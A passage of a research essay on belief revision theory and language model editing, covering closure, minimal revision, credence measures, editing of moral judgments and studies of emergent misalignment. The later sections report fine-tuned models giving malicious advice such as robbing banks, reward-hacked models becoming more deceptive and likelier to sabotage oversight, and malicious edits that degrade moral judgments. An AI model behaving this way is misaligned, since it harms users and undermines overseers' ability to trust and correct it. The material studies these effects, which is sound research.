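where ∗ is full-meet revision and ÷ is full-meet contraction. Contraction gives up a sentence by admitting the most plausible worlds in which it is false. An update is therefore always a revision followed by a contraction, and both operations satisfy the AGM postulates.

The proof of a later version of the theorem shows how to construct the two sentences. If K₁ and K₂ have no worlds in common, φ₁ is true in exactly the worlds of K₂, and φ₂ is a tautology, so the contraction does nothing. If they overlap, φ₁ is true in exactly the worlds they share, and φ₂ is false in exactly the worlds that only K₂ has. The revision cuts K₁ down to the shared worlds, and the contraction adds the missing ones. The proof uses K₂ to define both sentences, so we have to know the result of the update before we can say what the network "learned".

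This recipe works for any pair of belief sets, however the network got from one to the other. Suppose a network has learned to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, but after a botched update it outputs 1 only when all three are 0. Under the theorem, this change counts as a revision by the sentence "none of the inputs is 1", even if nothing in the training data suggested that sentence. The theorem is correct, but it applies to good and bad updates alike, so it is no evidence that training makes minimal changes.

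The description can also be strange. Adding Bob's profile to a bank's list of approvals keeps all the old worlds and adds one. In Aravanis's terms, the contraction then makes the whole change and the revision does nothing, so learning something about Bob counts as giving up a belief. Schwind and colleagues abandoned R2 because of this mismatch between worlds and approved cases.

Aravanis is dissatisfied with full-meet operations, which behave badly over a series of changes. His later theorem replaces them with better-behaved operations that also meet Darwiche and Pearl's conditions on repeated revision. It requires that the differences between each state of the network and any later state shrink as training proceeds, with no new differences appearing. For a binary output, this means the answer for each input changes at most once. Aravanis illustrates the condition with a network learning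 the "at least two" function and another learning to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images. He calls it a regularity that practical training often shows but doesn't guarantee. A single update satisfies the condition trivially, because the condition compares three states. A long series of updates can violate it if the network learns an answer and later loses it, as ROME-edited models do with earlier edits.

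### When minimal revision misses the truth

Minimal change has too many definitions. Learning theorists have also found that, under one precise definition, it can prevent an agent from ever reaching the truth.

Conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision are three ways to update a ranking of worlds when new information φ arrives. Conditioning discards every world in which φ is false. Lexicographic revision keeps all the worlds but moves every φ-world ahead of the others, preserving the order within each group. Minimal revision moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. After a single piece of information, all three give the agent the same beliefs but leave different rankings for the next update. Aravanis reports a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that, under suitable assumptions, conditioning and lexicographic revision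 can learn the truth whenever any method could, but minimal revision in general can't.

For example, a patient has flu, anaemia or both, and the doctor's tests can confirm either condition but never rule one out. The doctor considers flu alone most plausible, then anaemia alone, then both. The patient actually has both, and positive results for the two conditions alternate.

If she uses minimal revision, the first result leaves her believing in flu alone. The second result, for anaemia, moves the most plausible anaemia world, anaemia alone, to the front. She now believes the patient does not have flu, although a correct test has just confirmed flu. The next flu result moves flu alone back to the front, and so on forever. The possibility that the patient has both conditions never rises above third place.

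After the first result, lexicographic revision ranks flu alone first, flu with anaemia second and anaemia alone last. The result for anaemia then moves the combination to first place, where it stays. Conditioning reaches the same diagnosis by eliminating flu alone and anaemia alone.

Minimal revision would still fail with a different starting order. If the doctor ranked having both conditions as at least as plausible as having flu alone, she could never conclude that a patient had only flu, because every result she could receive would be compatible with both. The same goes for anaemia. She therefore has to rank having both last, and then she misdiagnoses the patient who has both. With lexicographic revision from that same order, she diagnoses all three patients correctly.

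Her revisions satisfy AGM at every step. She gives up her belief in flu because "anaemia alone" is the nearest world that fits the latest result, and her ranking keeps no trace of the previous result. The harm comes from changing the ranking as little as possible. A doctor who allows larger changes to it ends up with more stable beliefs.

This limit applies to one version of minimal change and depends on what the agent can observe. Baccini and colleagues (2025, also summarised by Aravanis) found that minimal revision can always learn the truth when there are finitely many possibilities and the agent can observe the negation of anything she can observe. If the doctor's tests could also rule out a condition, she could start by assuming that every patient had both conditions, and minimal revision would lead her to the right diagnosis each time.

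## Can closure under consequence be defined for a network's beliefs?

Closure requires an agent to accept whatever follows from what it accepts. A logician can stipulate which sentences are in the belief set K, but nobody can look up such a list in a language model, so experimenters have to choose which of the model's outputs or internal states count as acceptance. The same edited model can satisfy closure under one choice and violate it under another.

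### Four ways to read off a belief

The simplest method treats a model's answers as its beliefs. Most editing benchmarks either do this or check which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability. The result can change with the wording of the question, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently when asked again.

Token probabilities give a finer measure. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a model's credence in a claim p, meaning its degree of belief, from its response to the question "Is it the case that p?" The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might assent in other words or avoid the question. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and ignore every other response:

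cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model gives assent a probability of 0.60, dissent 0.15 and evasive answers 0.25, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. In practice, counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough. This definition of credence covers any claim one can turn into a question, but it measures only revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

A model can also state its confidence in words. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model is 80 per cent confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could give the title a probability of 0.8, or it could produce, with probability 1, the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An editor who wants to raise the confidence to 95 per cent has to choose which of these to change. Raising the title's probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged, while making a hedged sentence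 certain raises the title's probability to 1. Training on human ratings encourages models to put their uncertainty into words, but nobody knows which measure better reflects what a given model has learned. Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases such as "I am quite sure" out of their list of assents, so the two measures stay separate and can be compared.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look for beliefs in the model's internal representations. The usual ways of eliciting honest beliefs from people rely on bets and payments, which mean nothing to a language model, but researchers can inspect and alter all its activations. They set four standards for counting a representation as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing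 its output. To test for use, an experimenter might reverse the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and see whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain.

None of these standards is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes were detecting something that coincides with truth in simple sentences but not reliably in negated ones. Even a better probe might track what is true and easy to verify online, or what most Westerners believe, because both agree with the truth on any list of settled facts.

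The four methods can disagree because they draw on different parts of the computation. An edit trained on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" may not change the answer to "Is it the case that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?" In the artificial world of Hase and colleagues, editing widened the gap between the model stating a fact and calling it true. Probes read an intermediate layer, and later layers may override what the probes detect.

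The choice of method also affects how much incoherence an experimenter can find. Hofweber and colleagues don't require coherence in their definition of belief, so a model can have credences above one half in both p and its negation, which counts as a failure of rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of their criteria for counting a representation as belief. If an edited model's answers are incoherent enough, it has no beliefs on the matter and therefore none that violate closure. A fair test under their standards would first identify the representation using sentences unrelated to the edit, then apply it to the edit's consequences.

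### Agent, simulator or database

Hofweber and colleagues argue that many language models are arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because those norms do apply to people. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, sets a different standard for the model's internal states, which are good if they help to predict the next word. An accurate picture of the world may help, but a false picture that predicted the text better would be no worse for being false. So these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Nor should we expect them to be consistent, since models learn from text that contradicts itself, while people learn from a world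 that contains no contradictions.

Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states, so norms of coherence apply to those states. Hofweber and colleagues say the same about models that perceive the world through a camera and models whose developers chose the training text for its truth. They concede that raters can reward only answers they believe are true.

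Much of the evidence on ROME and MEMIT comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were only pre-trained. On this view, these models break no norm when they fail to draw consequences. Herrmann and Levinstein deny that we can infer how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some areas. A text predictor might likewise represent truth because doing so helps it predict. If it does, its failure to connect one represented truth with another is worth knowing about, whether or not we call it irrational.

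The argument from truth also supports consistency better than closure. Someone who believes both that the tower is in Rome and that it isn't must have a false belief, but someone who believes the premises of an argument and has no opinion on the conclusion may have none. The difference disappears once a model has a credence in every claim, because a low credence in a true conclusion is inaccurate.

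According to a second view, a model has no beliefs of its own and simulates the many people who wrote its training text. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit made without context leaves it unclear which writer's beliefs should change. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model might place it there when continuing an encyclopedia entry but in Paris when continuing a tourist's diary. Each simulated writer could still be consistent, and the edit would have reached only some of them. To test closure fairly, an experimenter would have to ask about the premises and the conclusion in the same context and voice.

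A third view compares the model to a database, which stores what people enter whether or not it is consistent. Developers are then at fault for contradictions and for any failure to update an edit's consequences. *ChainEdit*, which writes consequences into the weights as further edits, fits this view well. So does part of belief revision theory, which grew partly out of procedures for updating databases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The comparison is weakest on storage, because a network has no record for an editor to overwrite. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* likewise says that a fact "is not stored; it is enacted," though it is a conceptual essay without experiments.

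These views also differ on whether an edit should always succeed. A database should accept any authorised change, but an agent may have good reason to refuse one. Hase and colleagues note that developers want a model to accept trusted corrections, however much they conflict with its earlier beliefs, and to resist false claims from users and attempts to remove its safety training. Editing benchmarks don't distinguish the two situations. Belief revision theorists have developed accounts that drop the success postulate, such as screened revision, in which the agent rejects anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

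Existing models are probably part agent, part database and part simulator. Hase and colleagues find it hard to see a model trained on human ratings as only a database or simulator, but nobody knows how far such training has made it an agent. An inconsistent answer could therefore be irrational or a faithful copy of inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that researchers need training text of known consistency to tell which. Checking ordinary text for consistency is impractical, since even for sentences built from "and", "or" and "not", no known method can quickly decide in every case whether they can all be true together.

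Even a model with its own beliefs may not have learned to revise them. Hase and colleagues observe that the pre-training text and the raters' labels are both fixed, so neither kind of training requires the model to account for changes in the world. A few training steps towards "Rome" look like more text prediction, and there is little reason to expect them to cause rational belief revision. However, Hase and colleagues also cite a finding that, during fine-tuning, models sometimes rely more on sources that are more useful for predicting later data.

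### Should anyone edit models?

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue against treating models as editable stores of facts. In their view, direct editing can't systematically correct factual errors, and promoting it encourages people to trust models on matters of fact. They prefer three approaches with better defined goals. Retrieval keeps facts in a separate collection of documents and leaves language and inference to the model. Attribution ties generated text to identified sources, and concept erasure aims to prevent systematic bias. They accept that editing has helped explain how models work, but want developers to avoid uses of language models that depend on editing.

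*Knowledge Updating?* (2025) recommends reasoning from context instead of editing. It cites one report that a single ROME edit can make a model collapse and another that edits can worsen racial and gender bias.

Hase and colleagues reply that models have to be updatable. In many uses, a model should learn new facts as the world changes, and developers should be able to control particular beliefs, for example to remove sensitive information. They add that changing pre-training or fine-tuning doesn't seem to achieve this efficiently.

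Retrieval makes a new fact easy to add and withdraw, but the model still has to combine that fact with what it learned in training, and Pinter and Elhadad recognise that the two may conflict. If the documents place the tower in Rome and the model still answers that it is in France, the combined system violates closure just as an edited model would. The need for updates explains why a good editor would be valuable, but it is not a reason to think one is possible. Both sides doubt that current models hold coherent beliefs ready for editing, but they disagree about whether to try to fix this or work around it.

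### How a threshold breaks closure

Suppose the threshold for acceptance is 0.9, and a model has a credence of 0.92 in each of two independent claims, that the Louvre is in Paris and that the Colosseum is in Rome. The model accepts both claims but not their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. The conjunction follows from the two claims, so the accepted sentences are not closed under consequence, even though the credences obey the laws of probability.

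When a model is more confident in each claim, it takes more claims for closure to fail, but it still fails. With a threshold of 0.9, ten independent claims at 0.99 can be accepted together because their joint probability is 0.904, but eleven can't because theirs is 0.895. The same happens at any threshold below 1, given enough claims. A threshold of 1 would restore closure, but a language model gives at least a little probability to every possible next word, so it would accept nothing. In 1965 David Makinson, later one of AGM's three founders, described a related puzzle in which an author believes each statement in her book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake.

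Thresholds cause no trouble for consequences of a single premise. If p entails q, a coherent credence in q is at least as high as the credence in p. They therefore give no excuse to a model that accepts "A Labrador is a type of cow" but rejects "One type of cow is a Labrador". With several premises, the doubts can add up. For coherent credences,

1 − cr(conclusion) ≤ Σ (1 − cr(premise)).

Four premises with a credence of 0.92 each guarantee only that their conclusion has a credence of at least 0.68. A coherent model could therefore accept all four premises at the 0.9 threshold and correctly not accept the answer they entail to a four-step question.

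Recording only the model's most likely answer doesn't solve this. Suppose that after an edit, a model has a credence of 0.40 that the tower is in Rome, 0.35 that it is in Paris and 0.25 that it is in Lyon. The most likely city is Rome, but the most likely country is France, at 0.60. A benchmark that recorded only the top answers would show a failure of closure even though the model is coherent. This wouldn't happen if the edit raised Rome well above one half and the model remained sure that Rome is in Italy, so experimenters should report the new fact's probability as well as its rank. In MQuAKE, edited models often recall the premises but don't reach the conclusion. The gap is probably too large for lost certainty to explain, but the benchmark records answers and not credences.

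### In Rome but not in Italy

Suppose an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but denies that it is in Italy. The model may have failed to draw the conclusion, or it may have given up the belief that Rome is in Italy or the rule that links cities to their countries. Giving up the rule would not be absurd, since people commonly place St Peter's Basilica in Rome although it stands in Vatican City, which is not part of Italy. If the model has given up a premise, its beliefs may still be closed under consequence, and any fault lies in changing an old belief unnecessarily.

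The possible answers to four questions show the difference.

| Is the tower in Rome? | Is Rome in Italy? | Does the rule hold? | Is the tower in Italy? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Violates closure and consistency |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No opinion | Violates closure only |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Closure intact, a fact about Rome lost |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Closure intact, the rule lost |
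| No | Yes | Yes | No | The edit did not take hold in this context |

Most of these cases can't be distinguished by a test with questions only about Italy. MQuAKE distinguishes them better because it also checks whether the edited model recalls each single fact. RippleEdits checks the supporting facts before the edit, so if a model loses one during the edit, it appears to have failed to propagate the change. When a consequence depends on a rule, an experimenter also has to check that the model still accepts the rule.

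Credences allow a more exact check. Suppose the edited model's credence is 0.95 that the tower is in Rome, 0.96 that Rome is in Italy and 0.97 in the rule. The doubts (one minus each credence) add up to 0.12, so coherence requires a credence of at least 0.88 that the tower is in Italy, and a credence of 0.10 clearly violates this. If the edit has lowered the credence that Rome is in Italy to 0.15, the doubts add up to 0.93, so coherence requires only 0.07 and a credence of 0.10 is acceptable.

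Checking the premises helps only if the experimenter knows what follows from them. Hase and colleagues give several examples where this is unclear. In CounterFact, the correct answer to a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", but a Google search lists 13 professions for him. A model edited to say he is a lawyer could still call him an actor without contradiction. Another dataset used in editing research includes the claim that half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck, which is too vague to have definite consequences. Some consequences are only probable. A model that learns that a new species is a vertebrate should adjust its credence that the species is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much, and if they fall into two opposed camps, an average of their estimates represents neither.

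Almost all tests also replace a truth with a falsehood, and earlier research found that planting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. Corrections may also differ with respect to closure, because a model that is wrong about one fact may already be right about its consequences. In that case, a successful edit would make the model more coherent even if no other beliefs changed. Hase and colleagues suggest testing with events that happened after a model's training data ends, though these may not resemble the old misconceptions that developers most want to fix.

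### Weaker requirements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends full closure as a simplification that is hard to do without in a formal theory. There are several weaker requirements, which place different constraints on a weight update.

One approach, on which Sven Ove Hansson has done much of the work, replaces the belief set with a belief base, a list of the sentences that an agent holds independently of her other beliefs. Her other beliefs are derived from the base, and she drops them when they lose their support. Suppose the base contains "The tower is in Paris", "Paris is in France", "Rome is in Italy" and the rule that anything in a city is in that city's country. "The tower is in France" is then derived. If an edit replaces the first sentence with "The tower is in Rome", "The tower is in France" loses its support and "The tower is in Italy" is derived instead. This is the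 result that counts as correct in RippleEdits, and a belief base gives it without ranking "Rome is in Italy" above "The tower is in France".

A weight update would have to change the basic fact and let the derived facts follow. It is unclear whether models work this way. A model's training text may have mentioned many times that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so the model may have memorised this separately, which would make it as basic as the tower's city. The model's answers before an edit can't show which facts are basic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs separately, while Bob believes that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her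 to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Two models could likewise give the same answers before an edit and reasonably differ after it. If an experimenter infers a model's base from its response to an edit, they can't then use that base to judge the response. The requirement is easier to test if the experimenter controls the training text and can leave out the derived facts.

Belief bases also describe inconsistent models better than closed sets do. An edited model may output Rome as the tower's location under one prompt and Paris under another. If its beliefs also include that a building is in only one city, a closed set with all three beliefs contains every sentence in the language, but the model doesn't treat every sentence as true. A belief base can contain the three conflicting beliefs without containing every other sentence. External revision, one way of revising a base, passes through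 such an inconsistent state because the agent adds the new belief before removing its negation. Many edited models resemble this intermediate state.

Levi reads K as a set of commitments, which is fully closed by definition, so no update can violate closure. Tests then measure how well the model's answers match its commitments. After a good update, the model would correct itself when it can reason before answering or when somebody points out a conflict. Experimenters can test this by showing a model its own conflicting answers and asking it to resolve them. However, a model that does so may only be responding to the text in its prompt, and a model that merely predicts text may have no commitments.

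Gilbert Harman objected to closure as a rule for reasoners in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that someone who notices that her beliefs imply something absurd should often give up one of them instead of accepting the implication. She also shouldn't clutter her mind with trivial consequences, such as that the tower is either in Rome or made of cheese. On this view, a weight update doesn't need to add every consequence. Hase and colleagues similarly say that an agent shouldn't spend all its time making its beliefs coherent at the expense of its other goals, and they recommend controlling for compute when comparing editors. But a model that is asked directly about a consequence should still accept it or give up a premise, even if it had no need to store that consequence beforehand. Experimenters can check which it does by asking about the premises too.

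Another option is to require only those consequences that are a few inference steps away. Let Cn₁(A) be A together with everything that follows from it by one use of an inference rule. If Cn₁(K) ⊆ K, then K is fully closed under those rules, because every one-step conclusion is in K and its own one-step conclusions must therefore be in K too. To limit the number of steps, we have to count from a fixed starting list, such as a belief base B that includes the edit. We can then require the model to accept everything within two steps of B, without requiring anything further.

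Closure within a limited number of inference steps is testable, and RippleEdits comes close to testing it by staying within two steps of the edit. The number of steps depends on which inference rules are chosen and which facts the model has memorised rather than inferred. A transformer's fixed number of layers is a practical reason for setting some limit.

Probabilistic coherence avoids thresholds. It requires credences to obey the laws of probability, so that cr(p) and cr(¬p) add up to 1, and cr(q) is at least as high as cr(p) whenever p entails q. Hofweber and colleagues defend it with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. One measure of accuracy the theorem can use is the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are more accurate. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the tower is in Rome and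 0.6 that it isn't. Its score is 0.45 if the tower is in Rome and 0.65 if it isn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score lower in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the world is like, and that coherent sets have no such alternative. The argument applies to any system that aims at accuracy, which for Hofweber and colleagues includes models trained to be truthful but not models that only predict text.

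Experimenters can test for coherence without knowing which claims are true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but we do know that it is either even or odd, so a model's credences in those two claims should add up to 1. Such tests can cover only a sample of claims. They can also mislead if a model tends to answer "yes" to everything, because it will seem to believe both a claim and its negation. Experimenters also have to measure incoherence both before and after the edit, as Hase and colleagues did, because the model may already have been incoherent.

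Many different edits would leave a model's credences coherent. A model could become certain that the tower, Rome and the Colosseum are all in France and still obey every law of probability. Bayesian updating would narrow the options by deriving each new credence from the old ones and the evidence. But Hofweber and colleagues deny that this rule applies to present language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't observe the world. They treat an edit as an outside change to the model and apply norms of coherence only to the resulting state. Minimal change is about the difference between beliefs before and after an edit, so by the same reasoning it would be a standard for the people who design the edit, not for the model.

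## Do the same problems arise when the target is a norm?

A norm states what someone must, may or must not do. AGM grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's work on how a legislature can repeal a norm that a legal code implies. AI developers face a related problem when they train a model to give careful medical advice or to stop writing insecure code. They want to change how the model behaves in a certain kind of case, but they have no list of rules to amend.

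### Repealing a rule that other rules imply

Derogation is the legal term for removing a norm from a code. If the norm is a separate article that nothing else in the code implies, the legislature can just delete it. If several articles together imply the norm, the legislature has to remove at least one of them. Alchourrón and Makinson looked at what they called remainders, the largest parts of the code that do not imply the unwanted norm. There are often several, so they proposed ranking the articles to compare the remainders. A repeal has a definite result if one remainder ranks above the others.

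Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, give an example that shows why a ranking is necessary. A regulation contains two rules:

1. Brasilia is the capital of Brazil.
2. The federal administration must be in the capital.

Suppose rule 1 makes Brasilia the capital and rule 2 requires the administration to be in the capital. Together they imply that the administration must be in Brasilia. If the legislature repeals that implied rule, there are two remainders, or largest sets of rules that no longer imply it. One contains only rule 1 and the other only rule 2. If rule 1 is in the constitution and rule 2 is in an ordinary statute, a ranking by legal authority keeps rule 1 and drops rule 2. If the rules rank equally, a cautious legislature might keep only what the two remainders share, which is nothing.

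In the original example, the legislature instead enacts a third rule, that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. This conflicts with what the two old rules jointly imply, but not with either rule alone. The new code could keep rule 1, rule 2 or neither, and Maranhão and colleagues find a drawback in each option. If rule 1 stays, Brasilia might still receive a budget for housing an administration that has left. If rule 2 stays, the code doesn't say that Rio is the capital, but naming any other city would create a new contradiction. If neither stays, Brazil has no defined capital, and every law that mentions the capital becomes uncertain.

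Legal systems have principles for ranking rules. A rule from a higher authority defeats one from a lower authority, a later rule defeats an earlier one, and a specific rule defeats a general one. But these principles can conflict, as when a later general rule contradicts an earlier specific one, and lawyers may disagree about which rule is more specific. Maranhão and colleagues conclude that a logical theory should display the possible outcomes and leave the choice to legal argument.

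Relevance is no easier to apply to laws than to facts. In another of their examples, one rule makes every industry a free economic activity unless it appears on a list of public services, and aviation isn't on the list. A separate statute requires national investors to control airlines. The two seem unrelated until a new constitutional rule forbids discrimination between national and foreign capital in any free economic activity. The three rules can't all hold, so one of the old ones has to be given up.

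### Rules as pairs

A rule such as "if you borrow a book, you must return it" doesn't describe the world, so it fits awkwardly into a theory of beliefs. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, therefore replace AGM's sentences with pairs of sentences. A pair (a, x) means that x is obligatory if a is true. Consequence comes from input/output logic, which takes a set of rules and some facts and returns the resulting obligations. In its simplest form,

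out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

Here A is the set of facts and G the set of rules. We first take everything that follows from the facts, then collect the obligations of every rule whose condition is among those consequences, and finally add whatever those obligations imply.

The choice of logic affects how much a repeal has to remove. Suppose a town bans all parking on a street, which implies a ban on parking lorries. If the council repeals the lorry ban, it must also repeal the general ban, although it can keep a ban on every other vehicle. Suppose it then bans lorries again. Under recovery, an AGM postulate for giving up beliefs, adding a belief back restores everything that was lost with it. The simplest input/output logic violates recovery here because it doesn't allow reasoning by cases. It derives a ban for a known lorry and for a known car, but not for a vehicle of unknown type. A slightly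 stronger logic allows reasoning by cases and restores the general ban.

These theories assume that the norms form an explicit list, that a defined consequence relation determines what the list implies, and that a change affects only the rules that help imply the unwanted norm. Nobody can make those assumptions about norms held in a model's weights. Experimenters have to infer such norms from the model's behavior.

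### Editing moral judgments

*CounterMoral* adapts the triple format of factual edits to moral judgments, with an action as the subject and a judgment as the object. One edit changes GPT-2 XL's description of cheating on an exam from an illustration of "dishonesty" to one of "creativity". The main test has 300 actions for each of four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. The table gives the average scores as percentages. SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to determine when to use them.

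| Method | Edited judgment | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 16 | 18 |
| LoRA | 100 | 86 | 93 |
| ROME | 100 | 27 | 79 |
| SERAC | 100 | 75 | 73 |
| In-context editing | 100 | 81 | 57 |

ROME uses the action to find its key, so it does badly when the action is reworded. "Bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam". ROME passed most of the alias tests in RippleEdits, but people can describe an action in many more ways than they can name a person. *CounterMoral* suggests that LoRA may do better because models store moral judgments more diffusely than facts. A simpler explanation may be that LoRA doesn't tie its update to a single key.

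Every method scored almost perfectly on locality, but *CounterMoral* itself calls this test limited. The locality score is the average change in the probability of a judgment for similar actions. If the model gave that judgment a very low probability before the edit, the score would look good whatever the edit did.

These rewordings test syntax independence, not whether a new principle changes the model's judgments about the cases it covers. The dataset would be a good starting point for testing that. It has 30 broad actions for each theory, such as keeping promises, and ten specific versions of each, such as keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances. An experimenter could edit the judgment on a broad action and then ask the model about the specific versions, but *CounterMoral* edits and tests the two sets separately.

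### One edit, many scenarios

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects beyond the edited case. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either credit her teammates or exaggerate her own part. An edit either makes the model choose one of these actions or changes its judgment of an action. The researchers tested in-context editing, ROME and a form of fine-tuning on nine open-weight models, and in-context editing alone on 20 proprietary ones.

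A single benevolent edit could raise a model's accuracy on other moral scenarios, and a malicious one could lower it. ROME and fine-tuning generally had larger effects than in-context editing. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most, while those about duties were more stable. Newer proprietary models often resisted malicious instructions in the prompt.

Meanwhile, ROME edits barely affected general knowledge, changing an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's scores by at most 1.2 points on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. One of these tests may be unable to detect damage, since the unedited model scored an implausible 99.6 per cent on school maths problems that it had to answer without showing any working.

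Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that produces the target behaviour and leaves the model's response to every other input unchanged. By that definition, the shift across other scenarios is collateral change, even when it improves the model's conduct. They nevertheless present it as a capability of the method, with obvious risks. The shift also may not mean that the model has adopted a different principle. A malicious edit might make one answer more likely everywhere, which would lower accuracy on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong actions. An increase in accuracy is harder to explain that way.

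### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that norms spread comes from fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

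Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the wrong-advice datasets produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

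Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. This training gave the model only a score for each response, with no malicious text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned in many of the domains they tried. When they instead trained a model on real coding tasks where it could cheat to earn its reward, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

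Other experiments confirm the effect and show how much it varies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment in 17 to 35 per cent of answers, depending on the model and domain, and very little after training on good examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with ordinary chat making up half the data. Only one became clearly misaligned, and 18 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Even a badly affected model therefore behaves acceptably most of the time, so it is hard to say that it has accepted a new norm.

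Some of the measured misalignment may come from a general loss of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models and found that all of them gave coherent answers less often, by up to 26.5 percentage points. Discarding incoherent answers leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample, and a less capable model can score worse on alignment even if its aims haven't changed. The study trained each model only once per dataset, so its results don't show how much another run would differ.

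### Why training on bad conduct spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a change in the model's character. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they associate with a "toxic persona". Pushing the original model in this direction made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models the other way suppressed their bad answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a similar structure before any fine-tuning, which makes that structure a better candidate for a cause.

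A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this account. Models were trained on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted chemistry answers from an online forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. However, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned. It had little safety training to lose, so losing that training can't be the whole explanation.

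Researchers also disagree about whether a model could learn the narrow conduct alone. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) argues that the broad effect appears late in training. In its main example, stopping after 8 of 40 steps kept both the new skill and the model's alignment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as the model fitted its training data more closely. When they tried several learning schedules on risky financial advice, none produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was much better aligned. The findings may be compatible, since a model can keep fitting its examples more closely after its performance on the task has levelled off. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and others, who found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. If so, an editor who wants a local change in conduct has to counteract training's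 usual tendency to produce a broad one.

### Which cases should a norm reach?

An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome specifies the new fact, but the fine-tuning examples only show behavior, which can fit many norms. Six thousand insecure programs are compatible with "security doesn't matter", "harm users when they won't notice" and "act like a villain". The model's advice to rob a bank is collateral change if it learned that security doesn't matter, but an implication of the new norm if it learned to act like a villain. The educational examples suggest that models learn more than the code itself, since similar code had no broad effect when there was an innocent reason for writing it.

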